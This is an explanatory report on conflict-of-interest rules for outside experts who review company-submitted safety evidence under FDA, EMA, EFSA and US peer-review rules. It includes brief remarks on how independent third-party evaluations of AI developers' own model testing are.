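# Conflict-of-interest rules for independent review of industry-submitted safety evidence

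## What is reviewed, who reviews it, and what counts as a conflict of interest

A company that wants to sell a new medicine, pesticide or food additive usually has to show that it is safe, mostly with its own studies. Regulators review those studies and often ask outside experts to review them too. Conflict-of-interest rules set out what those experts must declare about their money, employers and past work, which ties disqualify them, and who can grant exceptions. The United States and the European Union have long used such rules for medicines, food, chemicals and pesticides. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, where developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and outsiders have to decide how far to trust the results.

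Industry-submitted evidence consists of the studies, test results and analyses that a company, called the sponsor, produces or pays for and then submits. Independent review is an assessment of that evidence by experts who did not produce it and do not answer to the sponsor.

That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the early 1990s, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, studied the expert committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* presents the committee's findings on conflicts of interest. Sponsors had increasingly turned to academic researchers to develop and test their products, so the experts whose advice the agency wanted often had ties to the companies. The committee thought this tension could be managed but not eliminated.

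### Why companies test their own products

The legal reason is that the company bears the burden of proof. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a company must test a drug, send the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, and get the agency's approval before selling it in the United States. European food law also puts the burden on the company. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the applicant has to prove that a product is safe before sale, and the authorities do not have to prove that it is dangerous to keep it off the market. The premise is that this protects health better because of the incentives it creates. A company will pay for testing if it cannot sell without evidence, but it would benefit from a lack of testing if it could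 sell until somebody proved harm.

Cost is another consideration. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* for the 2018 draft of that regulation puts the price of a study at between several thousand and several million euros, and objects to spending public money on work that will eventually help a company bring its product to market.

The sponsor also controls the product. Drug development begins with laboratory and animal studies before the FDA is involved, and at that stage the company may be the only one that has the compound or knows how to make it. Similarly, nobody outside an AI developer can test an unreleased model until the developer gives them access.

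Many citizens and organisations complained that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food and pesticide risks for the EU, relied mainly on studies that applicants had generated and paid for. A citizens' initiative to ban the weedkiller glyphosate raised similar concerns. The European Commission agreed that the concerns needed an answer but kept the burden of proof on applicants. Companies therefore still do the testing, and reviewers are responsible for checking whether the evidence can be trusted.

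### What this leaves a reviewer to check

Other people make most of the choices that shape the evidence before a reviewer sees it. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on conflicts of interest in medicine, lists the decisions that a clinical trial's lead investigator makes: which patients may enter, which end points to use (the outcomes that the trial measures), whether to attribute a side effect to the treatment, which statistics to run, and how to report the results. People outside the trial cannot see many of these decisions.

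Suppose a trial of a painkiller leaves out people with heart disease. This design flaw may make the drug look safer than it is for its real users. If the trial follows patients for only four weeks, the problem is the end point, because the trial will miss damage that appears in the third month even if the staff record everything honestly. The investigator might also have to judge whether a heart attack during the trial was due to the drug or the patient's age. A reviewer can catch all of these problems by reading the protocol and case records closely, provided that the sponsor supplies them.

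Omitted results are harder to detect, because a missing study leaves no trace in the application. A 2019 European Union law addresses this by requiring companies to notify EFSA when they commission or carry out a study to support an application, and the laboratories that do the work must notify it too. EFSA can then compare both sets of notifications with the application to see whether the company left out a study. The same law leaves the design of studies for a new product to the applicant, so EFSA may explain the rules in advance but may not advise on design.

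Finally, reviewers check how the evidence is interpreted. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) set standards for reviewing the federal government's own scientific documents. Under those standards, reviewers ask whether the methods suit the hypotheses and whether the conclusions follow from the analysis, and they separate scientific fact from professional judgment. They do not advise on policy questions, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable, which the government decides.

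A developer safety evaluation is a test or risk assessment that an AI company conducts or commissions of its own model or safeguards. It has similar weaknesses, because someone chose which tasks to use, how hard to push the model towards a dangerous ability, and which runs to report.

### Who does the reviewing

In many systems, the agency's own staff review the evidence first. For a new drug, the FDA puts together a team that includes physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists. The FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists the questions the team must answer, including whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether the proposed label is right.

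Outsiders serve on a standing advisory committee for a term. The members of the FDA's drug committees are mostly academic scientists and clinicians who serve as part-time government employees, which lets the agency pay them and show them confidential company data. They advise the agency, which makes the final decision. Members join before anyone knows which products the committee will review, so someone who had no conflict on joining may have one when a particular product is put on the agenda.

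Agencies form an ad hoc panel for one question and dissolve it afterwards. When the US Department of Energy wanted reviewers for technologies it was supporting, it had the American Society of Mechanical Engineers look for candidates across several scientific societies. Sometimes a contractor recruits the panel and runs the meeting, as the consulting firm Eastern Research Group has done for the US Environmental Protection Agency's draft chemical assessments. The contractor then screens the reviewers, and the agency has to trust that it did so properly.

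Experts whom the sponsor picks and pays fall outside independent review as defined above, even if their work is careful. For example, food companies have long hired panels of scientists to conclude that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe", a category exempt from the approval process for food additives.

Third-party evaluators of AI models are harder to classify. They are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims. METR, a research nonprofit in California, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when METR was still part of another organisation. OpenAI granted the access, and no regulator appointed METR. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for future work has an interest in keeping that goodwill, even if it takes no fee.

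### The definition of a conflict of interest

In 2009, the National Academies defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions concerning a primary interest.

The primary interest is the purpose of a professional role, which for a reviewer of safety evidence is to judge soundly whether the evidence shows what the sponsor claims. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends or students. Most are legitimate and do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest. Rules concentrate on money because officials can count it and companies exert their influence mainly through it, though it isn't necessarily more corrupting than ambition.

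A conflict of interest requires only a risk of bias. A reviewer who owns shares in the sponsor has a conflict from the day she starts the review, even if she would have written the same report without them. Calling this a conflict is a judgment about her situation and does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

People in that position tend to reply that money would never sway them, or that others should judge their work and leave their finances alone. The committee answered the first point by saying that outsiders usually cannot establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would badly invade the reviewer's privacy. It answered the second by saying that most people who depend on a review cannot judge its quality, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. It added that many scientific decisions are close calls, with respectable reasons on each side, so a reader has little to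 go on except whether the person deciding was trustworthy. This seems right, and it applies especially to safety reviews, where much of the underlying evidence is confidential.

A conflict of interest can bias a reviewer against the sponsor as well as in its favour. A scientist who consults for a rival manufacturer, for example, has a reason to find fault with the sponsor's evidence. The National Academy of Sciences' definition, which the Office of Management and Budget adopted as a benchmark, includes any interest that could give a person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage.

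Conflicts also vary in severity, which the 2009 committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much freedom the person has in making decisions. The potential harm depends partly on accountability. Independent review by colleagues makes a researcher's conflict less dangerous, but only if those colleagues have no conflicts of their own.

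### Bias, appearance and misconduct

Bias is a settled view on the question under review, and a person can be biased without having a financial interest. Suppose a committee member invented the technology that the committee is about to assess, but holds no patent and will earn nothing from its approval. US criminal law on financial interests would not apply to her. The National Academies called this "intellectual bias" and thought that excluding her might still be right. For a member whose own earlier research bears on the product, they suggested the milder option of hearing the member as a witness, without a vote.

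Bias should be kept separate from conflict of interest because the remedies differ. A panel can offset one strong opinion with another, and the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to look for a diversity of scientific views because reviewers with competing views may produce a sharper review. But adding a shareholder in the sponsor's competitor would not balance a panel that includes a shareholder in the sponsor.

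An appearance problem is a tie that breaks no financial-interest rule but would lead a reasonable observer to doubt the reviewer. For example, a reviewer might once have consulted for the sponsor for $2,500 a year but stopped some time ago. The law professor Richard Merrill discussed nearly the same case in a supplementary statement to the 1990s study. He found a past arrangement less worrying than a current one, even if the current one paid less, because the reviewer can only hope for more work and has no income from the sponsor to lose. Still, a member of the public who learned of the old fee after a favourable review might well doubt the reviewer's impartiality.

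The 2009 committee disliked separate rules for "perceived" conflicts. If rules contrast perceived conflicts with actual ones, people will conclude that a conflict is real only once money has changed somebody's mind. A loose test of appearances also lets uninformed suspicion damage people who behaved properly. Yet the committee held that conflict rules exist partly to sustain public confidence, which depends on appearances. Rule-writers can address both concerns by specifying suspect ties in advance, based on experience, and by asking what a reasonable person who knew the facts would think.

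Misconduct begins when the interest distorts the work. Suppose a reviewer with a current consulting contract deletes a paragraph about liver damage from her report. If she did it to please the sponsor rather than because she honestly thought the signal was noise, that is misconduct and calls for an investigation with evidence and a hearing. An outsider can't tell which reason she had. She had a conflict of interest either way, and a rule keeping her off the review would have made it unnecessary to determine her motive.

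### Independent of the sponsor, or of the agency

A reviewer can be independent of the company and still favour the body that commissioned the review. An agency that has already drafted its conclusion, or paid for the science behind it, may prefer reviewers who will not challenge it. The Office of Management and Budget's 2003 *Proposed bulletin on peer review and information quality* raised the concern that agencies often fund the research behind their regulations and then oversee its review.

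The 2005 version made finer distinctions. A university scientist who won an agency grant in open competition, for a project she designed, can generally still advise that agency on other matters. A scientist is less independent if she has a consulting contract with the office that sponsors the review or designed a study jointly with the agency. Repeated service as a reviewer also raises doubts about independence, so agencies should rotate their reviewers where expertise allows.

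A rule can be strict about reviewers' independence from the agency but less strict about their conflicts of interest. OMB Watch, a group that monitored the budget office, had complained that the two standards were unequal, and in January 2005 it found that the final bulletin had only somewhat reconciled them. For the most influential assessments, agencies had to exclude their own experts almost without exception, but they only had to "consider barring" scientists with a conflict of interest.

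The European Union addresses reviewers' ties to regulators partly by separating risk assessment from decision-making. EFSA assesses the risk, the Commission and the member states decide how to respond, and the law requires EFSA's panels to be independent of both those decision-makers and other interests. Rule-makers have to ask about reviewers' ties to companies and to regulators separately, since a declaration form that covers only company money will miss ties to regulators.

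### The order of work

The first decision is what to review, because whether a reviewer has a conflict depends on the subject. The FDA found that it could not tell whether a committee member was conflicted until it knew which product was on the agenda, and the Office of Management and Budget wanted the instructions to reviewers settled before anyone picked the reviewers. Screening comes next, using rules that define risk through legal tests and thresholds. Exemptions and waivers follow, and their terms are best written before a particular candidate seems indispensable. Only then should someone, preferably not the sponsor, choose and pay the reviewers. Enforcement comes last but needs planning from the start, because an unchecked declaration depends entirely on the signer's honesty.

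## Deciding which company evidence must be independently reviewed

The main US government rule on outside scientific review covers documents that agencies publish but excludes most studies that companies submit. The Office of Management and Budget issued this rule, its peer-review bulletin, in December 2004 and published it in January 2005. Before the bulletin, some agencies had no peer-review policy, and others did not always follow theirs.

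### What triggers a review

If an agency plans to disseminate "influential" scientific information, specialists who did not work on the document must review it before release. Disseminating scientific information means distributing facts, data, models or assessments to the public as the agency's official view. This excludes drafts that circulate only inside government, and papers by professors with federal grants, as long as the papers do not represent the agency's views. Information is influential if the agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private-sector decisions.

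The bulletin applies to a study that a company gives to the government only if an agency adopts the study as the basis for an influential finding of its own, for example that a certain behaviour causes a disease. A company study that stays in an application file therefore never triggers a review.

For most influential information, the agency chooses the form of review. It weighs how new and complex the science is, how much depends on the information, what review it has already had, and what more review would cost. Letters from a few experts may be enough for a document in one discipline, while a panel suits harder cases because its members can learn from each other. Publication in a scientific journal may count as adequate review, but not automatically, because journals vary in rigour and their referees may not have considered the questions that matter to a regulator. The agency must publish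 the reviewers' names and their report, but it doesn't have to disclose which reviewer made which comment.

Stricter requirements apply to a "highly influential scientific assessment". An assessment pulls together a body of evidence and usually relies on judgment to fill the gaps, as when an agency estimates the health risk of a chemical. It is highly influential if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to other agencies. The agency must give reviewers enough information about the key studies and models to understand how it reached its conclusions. It must also publish its instructions to the reviewers and a written response to their report and, where feasible, let the public comment on the draft.

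According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005), the budget office expected only one or two dozen such assessments a year and estimated that reviewing each would cost about $50,000, compared with about $5,000 for a review by letter.

### How agencies choose the reviewers

Expertise comes first in choosing reviewers. A panel reviewing a statistical model, for example, needs someone who can audit the calculations. Agencies must consider asking the public and scientific societies to nominate reviewers. Balance on a panel means a range of respected scientific views and disciplines. The Office of Management and Budget specified that it does not mean a seat for each interest group.

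The conflict-of-interest test depends on the reviewer's legal status. Federal ethics law applies to government employees, including outsiders an agency hires temporarily. For everyone else, the agency adopts or adapts the National Academy of Sciences' policy and considers expert-witness work, speaking fees and grants as well as shareholdings.

An agency's own scientists may not review its highly influential assessments. The one exception is a scientist from another agency in the same department who has no management or policy role and whose expertise the agency cannot find elsewhere. The department's secretary or deputy secretary must approve the choice in writing. Agencies must also rotate reviewers on these assessments unless they cannot replace a reviewer's expertise.

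### The exemption for product approvals

The bulletin exempts seven kinds of information, including national security matters, routine statistics and financial data. Agencies can also skip review for urgent health findings, such as results from a recent clinical trial if peers adequately reviewed the trial before it began.

The most important exemption for company evidence covers information that an agency disseminates in "an individual agency adjudication or permit proceeding". An adjudication is a decision about a particular party rather than a general rule. The exemption expressly includes registrations, approvals and licences, the proceedings in which companies submit most of their safety studies.

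An exception applies only if the agency determines both that peer review is practical and appropriate and that the information is scientifically or technically novel or likely to set a precedent for later proceedings. The Office of Management and Budget explained "novel" as a major change in accepted practice, so evidence on a pesticide with a new active ingredient might not count as novel if the company tested the ingredient with standard animal studies. The agency makes both determinations itself, and nobody can use the bulletin to challenge them in court, because it creates no enforceable rights.

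For example, Wagner and Michaels (2004), in *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science*, searched an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database for studies of the oral toxicity of the weedkiller atrazine. They found nine studies, of which the manufacturer Ciba-Geigy had conducted eight. The sponsor of the ninth was unclear.

If a manufacturer feeds atrazine to rats for two years and submits the results to support the chemical's registration, EPA staff will read the study, but the bulletin does not require anyone outside the agency to read it. If EPA scientists ran the same experiment equally well, at the same doses, and planned to announce the result as the agency's finding, the EPA would have to get it peer reviewed first and publish the reviewers' names and report, because a finding about a widely used weedkiller would probably be influential.

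If the EPA later uses a company's exempt study in a general regulation, the bulletin applies to what the agency disseminates then. But the reviewers will be reading the agency's overall assessment, and Wagner and Michaels doubted that they would examine each underlying company study closely.

### The dispute over agency-funded scientists

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Proposes Draft Peer Review Standards for Regulatory Science* (2003) contained the first draft of the bulletin. The draft exempted all individual adjudications and permit applications, including those involving novel science. Its treatment of reviewers who receive agency money was more contentious.

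For the most significant information, the draft listed circumstances that counted against a reviewer, including a financial interest in the matter, recent advocacy on it, and repeated recent reviews for the same agency. Currently receiving or seeking substantial agency funding also counted, even if it was a research grant paid through a university. An agency that needed a reviewer who appeared biased had to appoint another with "a contrary bias". The Office of Management and Budget argued that agencies had begun to ask about reviewers' ties to companies but mostly neglected reviewers' ties to the agencies themselves.

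Commenters objected that the funding test could exclude the best-qualified scientists. Critics also thought the draft paid more attention to conflicts of interest involving agencies than to those involving regulated industries. The American Bar Association accepted agency funding as a factor but said that money from a company or citizen group with a stake in the outcome was an equal concern. The American Association for the Advancement of Science objected to the advocacy test because it feared that a scientist could be excluded as a reviewer for having said, on good evidence, that certain airborne particles cause asthma in children. The Congressional Research Service also recorded supporters, including the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses.

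The complaint about industry ties was partly fair. The draft counted any financial interest in the matter against a reviewer, which would cover many company ties, but it described agency grants and contracts in much more detail.

After receiving 187 comments, the Office of Management and Budget published its *Revised Information Quality Bulletin on Peer Review* in April 2004. The revision no longer disqualified scientists for winning a research grant in a peer-reviewed competition, dropped the contrary-bias requirement, and raised the financial threshold for the strictest reviews from $100 million to $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce then withdrew its support, partly because it thought agencies had too much discretion and affected companies had no way to contest an agency's choices. Twelve members of Congress objected that agencies would not have to disclose publicly that they had appointed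 a reviewer with a conflict. The final bulletin only tells agencies to consider public disclosure, though they must report such appointments to the budget office each year.

The exception for grants won on merit was reasonable. But most of this dispute was about who should review the government's own documents, and it changed little for company studies.

### The argument for equal treatment

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, and David Michaels, a public health researcher, argued that the research companies control most needed outside scrutiny but received the least under federal law.

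They first argue that regulators depend heavily on this evidence, since company studies are often all there is for pesticides and new chemicals. Companies also have a reason to make their products look safe, and their control over design and reporting lets them do so without committing fraud. They can even suppress results by stopping a study early and blaming the budget, or by holding back a finished study and claiming it needs confirmation. Outsiders could catch such choices by repeating the study, but they rarely have the money.

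Outright fabrication is rarer because the penalties are severe, but it happens. In the 1970s a contractor falsified safety tests that pesticide manufacturers had to submit, apparently to save time and money rather than to produce a particular result. As evidence of subtler bias, Wagner and Michaels cited a *Journal of the American Medical Association* review of 1,140 studies, which found industry-sponsored ones significantly more likely to favour the sponsor. They acknowledged that this correlation does not prove sponsors biased the research. Most of their evidence also came from medicine, so it supports their case less directly for pesticides and industrial chemicals.

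The legal half of the argument is stronger. A 1999 law lets the public request the data behind federally funded studies that agencies use in regulation, but it does not cover privately funded ones. Richard Merrill, who chaired a National Academies committee on the subject, was concerned about this unequal treatment. Another law lets people file complaints about the quality of information that agencies disseminate, but the budget office's guidelines exempt adjudications. Federal investigators can pursue fabrication and plagiarism by federally funded researchers, but the misconduct rules do not cover private research. The EPA's peer review policy had a similar gap, since it concentrated on the agency's own work products.

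### Do other safeguards make up the difference?

Treating government and company research differently has a reasonable defence. When the EPA relies on its own study, it needs outside reviewers because it would otherwise be judging its own work. EPA staff are already outsiders to a study that a company submits, so on this view their review serves the same purpose as peer review of a government study.

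Staff can also examine evidence more closely than most peer reviewers. Pesticide reviewers at the EPA may examine the original data, whereas journal referees often see only the manuscript, so a peer-reviewed academic paper may well have had less scrutiny than a pesticide study. But Wagner and Michaels warned that an agency might not have the underlying data unless an official required it as a condition of approval.

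Laboratory rules provide another safeguard. The EPA prescribes detailed protocols for many toxicity tests, and its good laboratory practice rules set general requirements for conducting the studies that companies submit. A company that must follow a fixed protocol has less room to choose a convenient design. The chemical industry also says that companies have led the way on some newer research standards, partly to answer doubts about the science they fund. Henry and Conrad wrote about these standards in *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* while both worked for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association.

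Protocols work best for routine laboratory tests and leave researchers more discretion in studies of wildlife or of what happens to a pesticide in soil and water. Even a strict protocol cannot stop a company from hiding a bad result, and it may not specify which unexpected effects researchers must record. How much this matters is uncertain, and Wagner and Michaels conceded that nobody had systematically ranked company studies by the amount of discretion left to the researcher.

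Conrad also argued that the EPA undervalued private research, such as studies on human volunteers and newer models of how chemicals cause cancer. Wagner replied in *EPA's Lag in Responding to Scientific Advancements* that Conrad had not shown this research to be reliable. Their disagreement is hard to settle unless independent scientists examine the studies, which is a reason for outside review whoever is right.

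Referral to an expert committee brings in outsiders, but only for some decisions. US pesticide law provides for a Scientific Advisory Panel to review the scientific basis of major regulatory proposals, a category that excludes ordinary registrations. The same law calls for peer review of studies that the government carries out or pays for, but not of company studies. The FDA can send a drug application to an advisory committee. For drugs with a new active ingredient, a 2007 law required the agency either to do so or to explain in its decision letter why it had not. This is a useful model for rule-writers because the agency keeps its discretion but must give reasons for skipping the review.

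Together these safeguards weaken the claim that company evidence escapes scrutiny. They do not address the narrower complaint that often no independent scientist is in a position to notice when agency staff misjudge a company's study. I find that complaint convincing on the evidence.

### How trade secrets narrow the pool of reviewers

Outside experts cannot review a study they are not allowed to see. Companies can mark information as confidential when they think competitors could use it. Under US chemicals and pesticide law, they have often marked health and safety studies as confidential, as well as formulas and manufacturing methods. The laws discourage secrecy for safety studies, but Wagner and Michaels found that the EPA had made confidentiality very easy to claim.

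In most programmes a company could claim confidentiality just by stamping the document. It did not have to give a reason and faced no penalty for a baseless claim, and the agency generally treated the claim as valid until somebody requested the document. Officials risked up to a year in prison if they wrongly released a trade secret, so it was much safer for them not to challenge the claim.

A 1992 study by Hampshire Research Associates found confidentiality claims in more than 90% of the notices that companies filed before manufacturing new chemicals. When the EPA required companies to justify their claims at the start, the number of claims fell by as much as 50–60%. In another review, the agency found no merit in over a fifth of the claims on health and safety studies.

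These figures are old, and Congress amended the chemicals law in 2016 to make companies justify most claims when they submit them, but they still show how secrecy affects review. Only officials with clearance and contractors the agency had authorised could read the confidential files. Staff had to discuss them in secure areas and lock up their notes. Outside scientists could not fully evaluate the methods the EPA used to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure, because those methods relied on confidential data. In one case involving biotechnology products, environmental groups waited three years for documents, which arrived after the agency had approved the licence.

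CropLife America, the pesticide manufacturers' association, made a similar complaint when secrecy worked against industry. It objected to the EPA's use of proprietary computer models that the public could not inspect, and warned that people would challenge the resulting decisions as "black box" exercises unless the agency showed that independent experts had validated the models.

Confidential evidence can still be independently reviewed. The 2004 bulletin requires reviewers to respect confidential business information, and the FDA's outside committee members already see company data. But each restriction shrinks the pool of reviewers, and the remaining experts are more likely to have worked for the agency or the sponsor. A small pool also makes it easier to argue that an expert with a conflict of interest is indispensable and should get a waiver.

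### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* in May 2025. It lists unbiased peer review and the absence of conflicts of interest among the qualities federal science should have. It also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, as far as the law allows. In June 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave agencies guidance on carrying out the order.

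The publication requirement could make more company data public when an agency relies on that data for an influential finding, but trade-secret law still limits what the agency can release. Neither the list of qualities nor the publication requirement makes an agency send a company's application to outside reviewers.

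## Screening a reviewer: declarations, tests and thresholds

A reviewer declares her financial interests, jobs and relationships, and officials decide which of them would be conflicts in reviewing the product. Agencies can reach different decisions from the same declaration, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply several agencies' rules to one hypothetical candidate.

The FDA wants a cardiologist at a large university to join a committee that will discuss a company's new blood-pressure drug. She owns $12,000 of the sponsor's shares. Her husband earns $8,000 a year advising a rival company on its own blood-pressure drug. Her university holds a $300,000 grant from the sponsor to study a different drug, but she has no part in that work. Eighteen months ago, the sponsor paid her $5,000 to speak about heart disease at an event it organised.

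### What FDA committee members declare

The FDA screens reviewers mainly under two rules. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, covers financial conflicts, and a regulation for federal employees, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers the appearance of a conflict. Both appear on the agency's web page *Advisory Committee Laws, Regulations and Guidance*.

The FDA (2008) published a ten-step guide to applying the statute. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FDA withdrew the guide in 2019 to update it and still had no replacement in March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required one. The guide's waiver policies therefore no longer apply, but its account of the legal tests is still useful because it follows the statute and the government-wide regulations, which remain in force.

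Under the 2008 procedure, staff used the agenda to list the companies that the committee's advice could affect, including the sponsor and the makers of closely competing drugs. They sent the list to each member with a disclosure form. If a member reported a relevant interest in a company that staff had missed, staff added the company to the list and checked whether other members had interests in it.

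FDA's *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report for Special Government Employees* (2001), an early edition of the form, asked members for detailed information. For each shareholding, they gave the owner, the number of shares, their value, and their proportion of net worth (less than 5%, 5–15% or more than 15%). For each research grant, they reported how much went to the institution and to themselves, and their role in the work. They also listed jobs, consulting, patents, expert-witness work and paid talks. They had to report ties to a listed company even if those ties had nothing to do with the product on the agenda. A final question covered anything else that might look like a conflict, such as a lawsuit or a gift of research materials.

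The form in use in 2026 covers similar topics, as GAO describes it. Members report talks and expert-witness work from the last 12 months only, but there is no time limit for other past relationships. The cardiologist can therefore leave her talk out of the speaking section. On the 2001 edition, she would still have had to mention it under past interests if it was relevant to the subject of the meeting.

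The professor might not declare her university's grant at all. The 2001 instructions required university employees to report only what they knew about their employer's finances, and gave them no duty to ask. The FDA suggested that department chairs and others with authority over research could prevent an accidental conflict by asking. Limiting the declaration to what a professor knows is fair, since she can't know about every contract at her university, but it means the agency may never learn of some interests that the law attributes to her.

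Members also file a general financial report (Form OGE 450) and a questionnaire on foreign activities. FDA's *Special Government Employees (SGEs) Resources* states that they must file even if their committee did not meet that year. On the general report they list assets and sources of income from the past 12 months, but the FDA does not ask for the amounts. Only the form for a particular meeting gives officials the figures they need to judge the size of an interest.

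The FDA keeps all these declarations confidential, as government ethics regulations require, and officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose.

### The financial test: 18 U.S.C. 208

A committee member breaks this law if she takes part personally and substantially in a particular matter that she knows will affect her financial interests, or those of certain people and organisations close to her. The effect must be direct and predictable. All of these conditions must hold, so a reviewer can have a large interest in a company and still be free to serve.

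A member participates personally if she does the work herself, and substantially if her contribution matters. Giving advice is enough, so a member who discusses a drug and votes on it is participating, even though the FDA makes the final decision.

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. An application to sell one drug and a labelling change for a whole class of drugs both qualify, but a matter that affects companies in general does not. For example, the FDA decided that its Risk Communication Advisory Committee was not dealing with a particular matter when it discussed a template for recall press releases. The template could have applied to any product the agency regulates, so no member needed to step aside.

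An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's decision and the financial interest. It is predictable if the possibility is real and not speculative. The size of the gain or loss does not matter at this stage. A member whose shares might rise by $50 meets the test, as does one who might make $50,000, and the two can be treated differently only under the exemptions for small holdings.

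The law counts only current interests, but it also imputes other people's interests to the member. These include the interests of her spouse, her minor children and her general business partners, of any organisation where she is an employee, officer, director, trustee or general partner, and of any employer with whom she is negotiating or has an arrangement about a future job.

The cardiologist's shares meet the test because the committee's advice could affect the company's value. They are a conflict unless an exemption applies.

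The law treats her husband's financial interests as her own, but not the interests of every company that pays him, so his income matters only if the meeting could affect it. It probably could, because the rival might have less use for his advice if the new drug took sales from its own. If he advised the same company on a cancer drug instead, the link between the committee's vote and his income would probably be too speculative to count.

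The law also imputes the university's interests to her because she works there. But the sponsor's grant pays for research on another drug, and the 2008 guide gives a nearly identical case as an example of an interest that a meeting would not ordinarily affect. The sponsor paid for the talk long ago and owes her nothing more, so neither the grant nor the talk is a financial conflict.

### The appearance test: 5 CFR 2635.502

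A member who passes the financial test must also pass a second one, which is whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. The FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations* (2016) explains how the agency decides this. It was still a draft in March 2026, but the FDA presented it on its website as a description of its policy.

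The regulation names two situations. In one, the matter would directly and predictably affect the finances of someone in the member's household. "Household" here is broader than the family the criminal statute covers and can include an adult child, a parent or an unrelated housemate. A guest who stays for less than a month does not count.

The other situation arises when a party to the matter is, or has as its representative, someone with whom the member has a "covered relationship". The sponsor is nearly always a party, and a company that licenses the product may be one too. Covered relationships include:

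- current or prospective business dealings, other than ordinary purchases
- relatives with whom the member is close
- organisations that she worked for or advised in the past year
- organisations that her spouse, parent or dependent child works for or advises, or hopes to
- organisations in which she takes an active part, beyond paying dues or donating

This test covers ties that the criminal statute does not. For example, a member might have a consulting contract with the sponsor on an unrelated product. A vote on the sponsor's new drug may have no predictable effect on that contract, so she may have no financial conflict, but she still has a covered relationship with a party.

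A catch-all provision covers other ties that might raise doubts about a reviewer's impartiality, such as a close friendship with the person who holds the drug's patent. The FDA usually disregards relationships that ended more than a year ago, unless the relationship with the sponsor was long and lucrative or the reviewer worked on the product itself.

The cardiologist's talk falls outside the one-year period, and a single general lecture probably does not suggest the close ties that would justify an exception. If she had spoken about the new drug, staff might treat the talk as past involvement with the product.

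The university's grant raises no appearance problem while she is an ordinary professor. It would if she were dean of the medical school, even with no role in the research, because the FDA considers the sponsor's payments to organisations that a member helps to lead. Her husband's work gives her a covered relationship with the rival, but the rival is not normally a party to the sponsor's application. His income matters under this test only through its effect on the household's finances, which the financial test has already covered.

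If the FDA finds an appearance problem, the member must stay out of the discussion unless the agency authorises her to take part.

Few invited members drop out during screening. GAO counted 496 invitations to the 17 meetings that the FDA's two opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. In 15 cases (about 3%), the member stepped aside or the FDA excluded them. The same happened with 57 of 673 invitations (about 8%) to the cancer drugs committee between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024. These figures may understate how many experts have conflicts, since some with obvious ties may never have joined a committee.

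The tests also don't cover some of the people who speak at meetings. Industry representatives do not vote and are exempt from the conflict rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner said the agency would remove them from committees where the law allowed. Guest speakers fill in a similar disclosure form, but the FDA can let them speak despite a conflict, without a formal waiver, as long as they announce their interests. The FDA encourages members of the public to disclose their interests but doesn't require it. Several who spoke at the opioid meetings said the drug's maker had paid for their travel or lodging.

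### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, adopted its current policy in December 2024 after a review prompted by EU court rulings (EMA, 2024). The policy took effect on 1 May 2025. EMA starts by sorting an expert's interests into categories, some of which rule out any work for the agency, whereas the FDA starts with the agenda of a meeting.

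Direct interests include working for a drug company, advising it, owning its shares, receiving personal fees from it and holding patents. Indirect interests include running a company-sponsored clinical trial, company funding for the expert's work at her institution, and direct interests held by her spouse or partner, parents or children. The definition of a drug company includes contract research firms and consultancies that work on medicines, so an expert can't avoid the rules by working for a company's contractor. Experts need not declare holdings in independently managed, diversified funds.

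The effect of an interest depends on its type, whether it is current, and the role that the expert would play. EMA is strictest with the chairs of its scientific committees. It also places extra limits on rapporteurs, the members who lead the assessment of a product. The main rules for interests in drug companies are these:

| Interest | Committee chair | Rapporteur | Ordinary member |
|---|---|---|---|
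| Current job, or shares held now | No EMA work | No EMA work | No EMA work |
| General advice to a company, ended within three years | Cannot be chair | Cannot lead on any of the company's products | No part in any of the company's products |
| Advice on one product, ended within three years | Cannot be chair | Cannot lead on that product or others for the same condition | No part in that product |
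| Running a company's trial now | Cannot be chair | Cannot lead on that product or others for the same condition | No part in that product or others for the same condition |
| Company grant that supports the expert's work | Steps aside for the company's products | Cannot lead on the company's products | No restriction |
| Direct interest of a close family member | Steps aside for the company's products | Cannot lead on the company's products | No part in the company's products |

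General advice has wider consequences than advice on one product because it ties the expert to the company as a whole. The three-year period also applies to past jobs and past work running company trials. It does not apply to shares, so an expert who sells hers faces no further restriction.

EMA screens committee members before it formally accepts their nominations. It then publishes every expert's declaration and CV on its website, with a label showing whether the expert has direct interests, indirect interests or none. Committee minutes record any restrictions on participants. A journalist can therefore check whether EMA applied its own rules to a named expert, but could not do the same with an FDA declaration.

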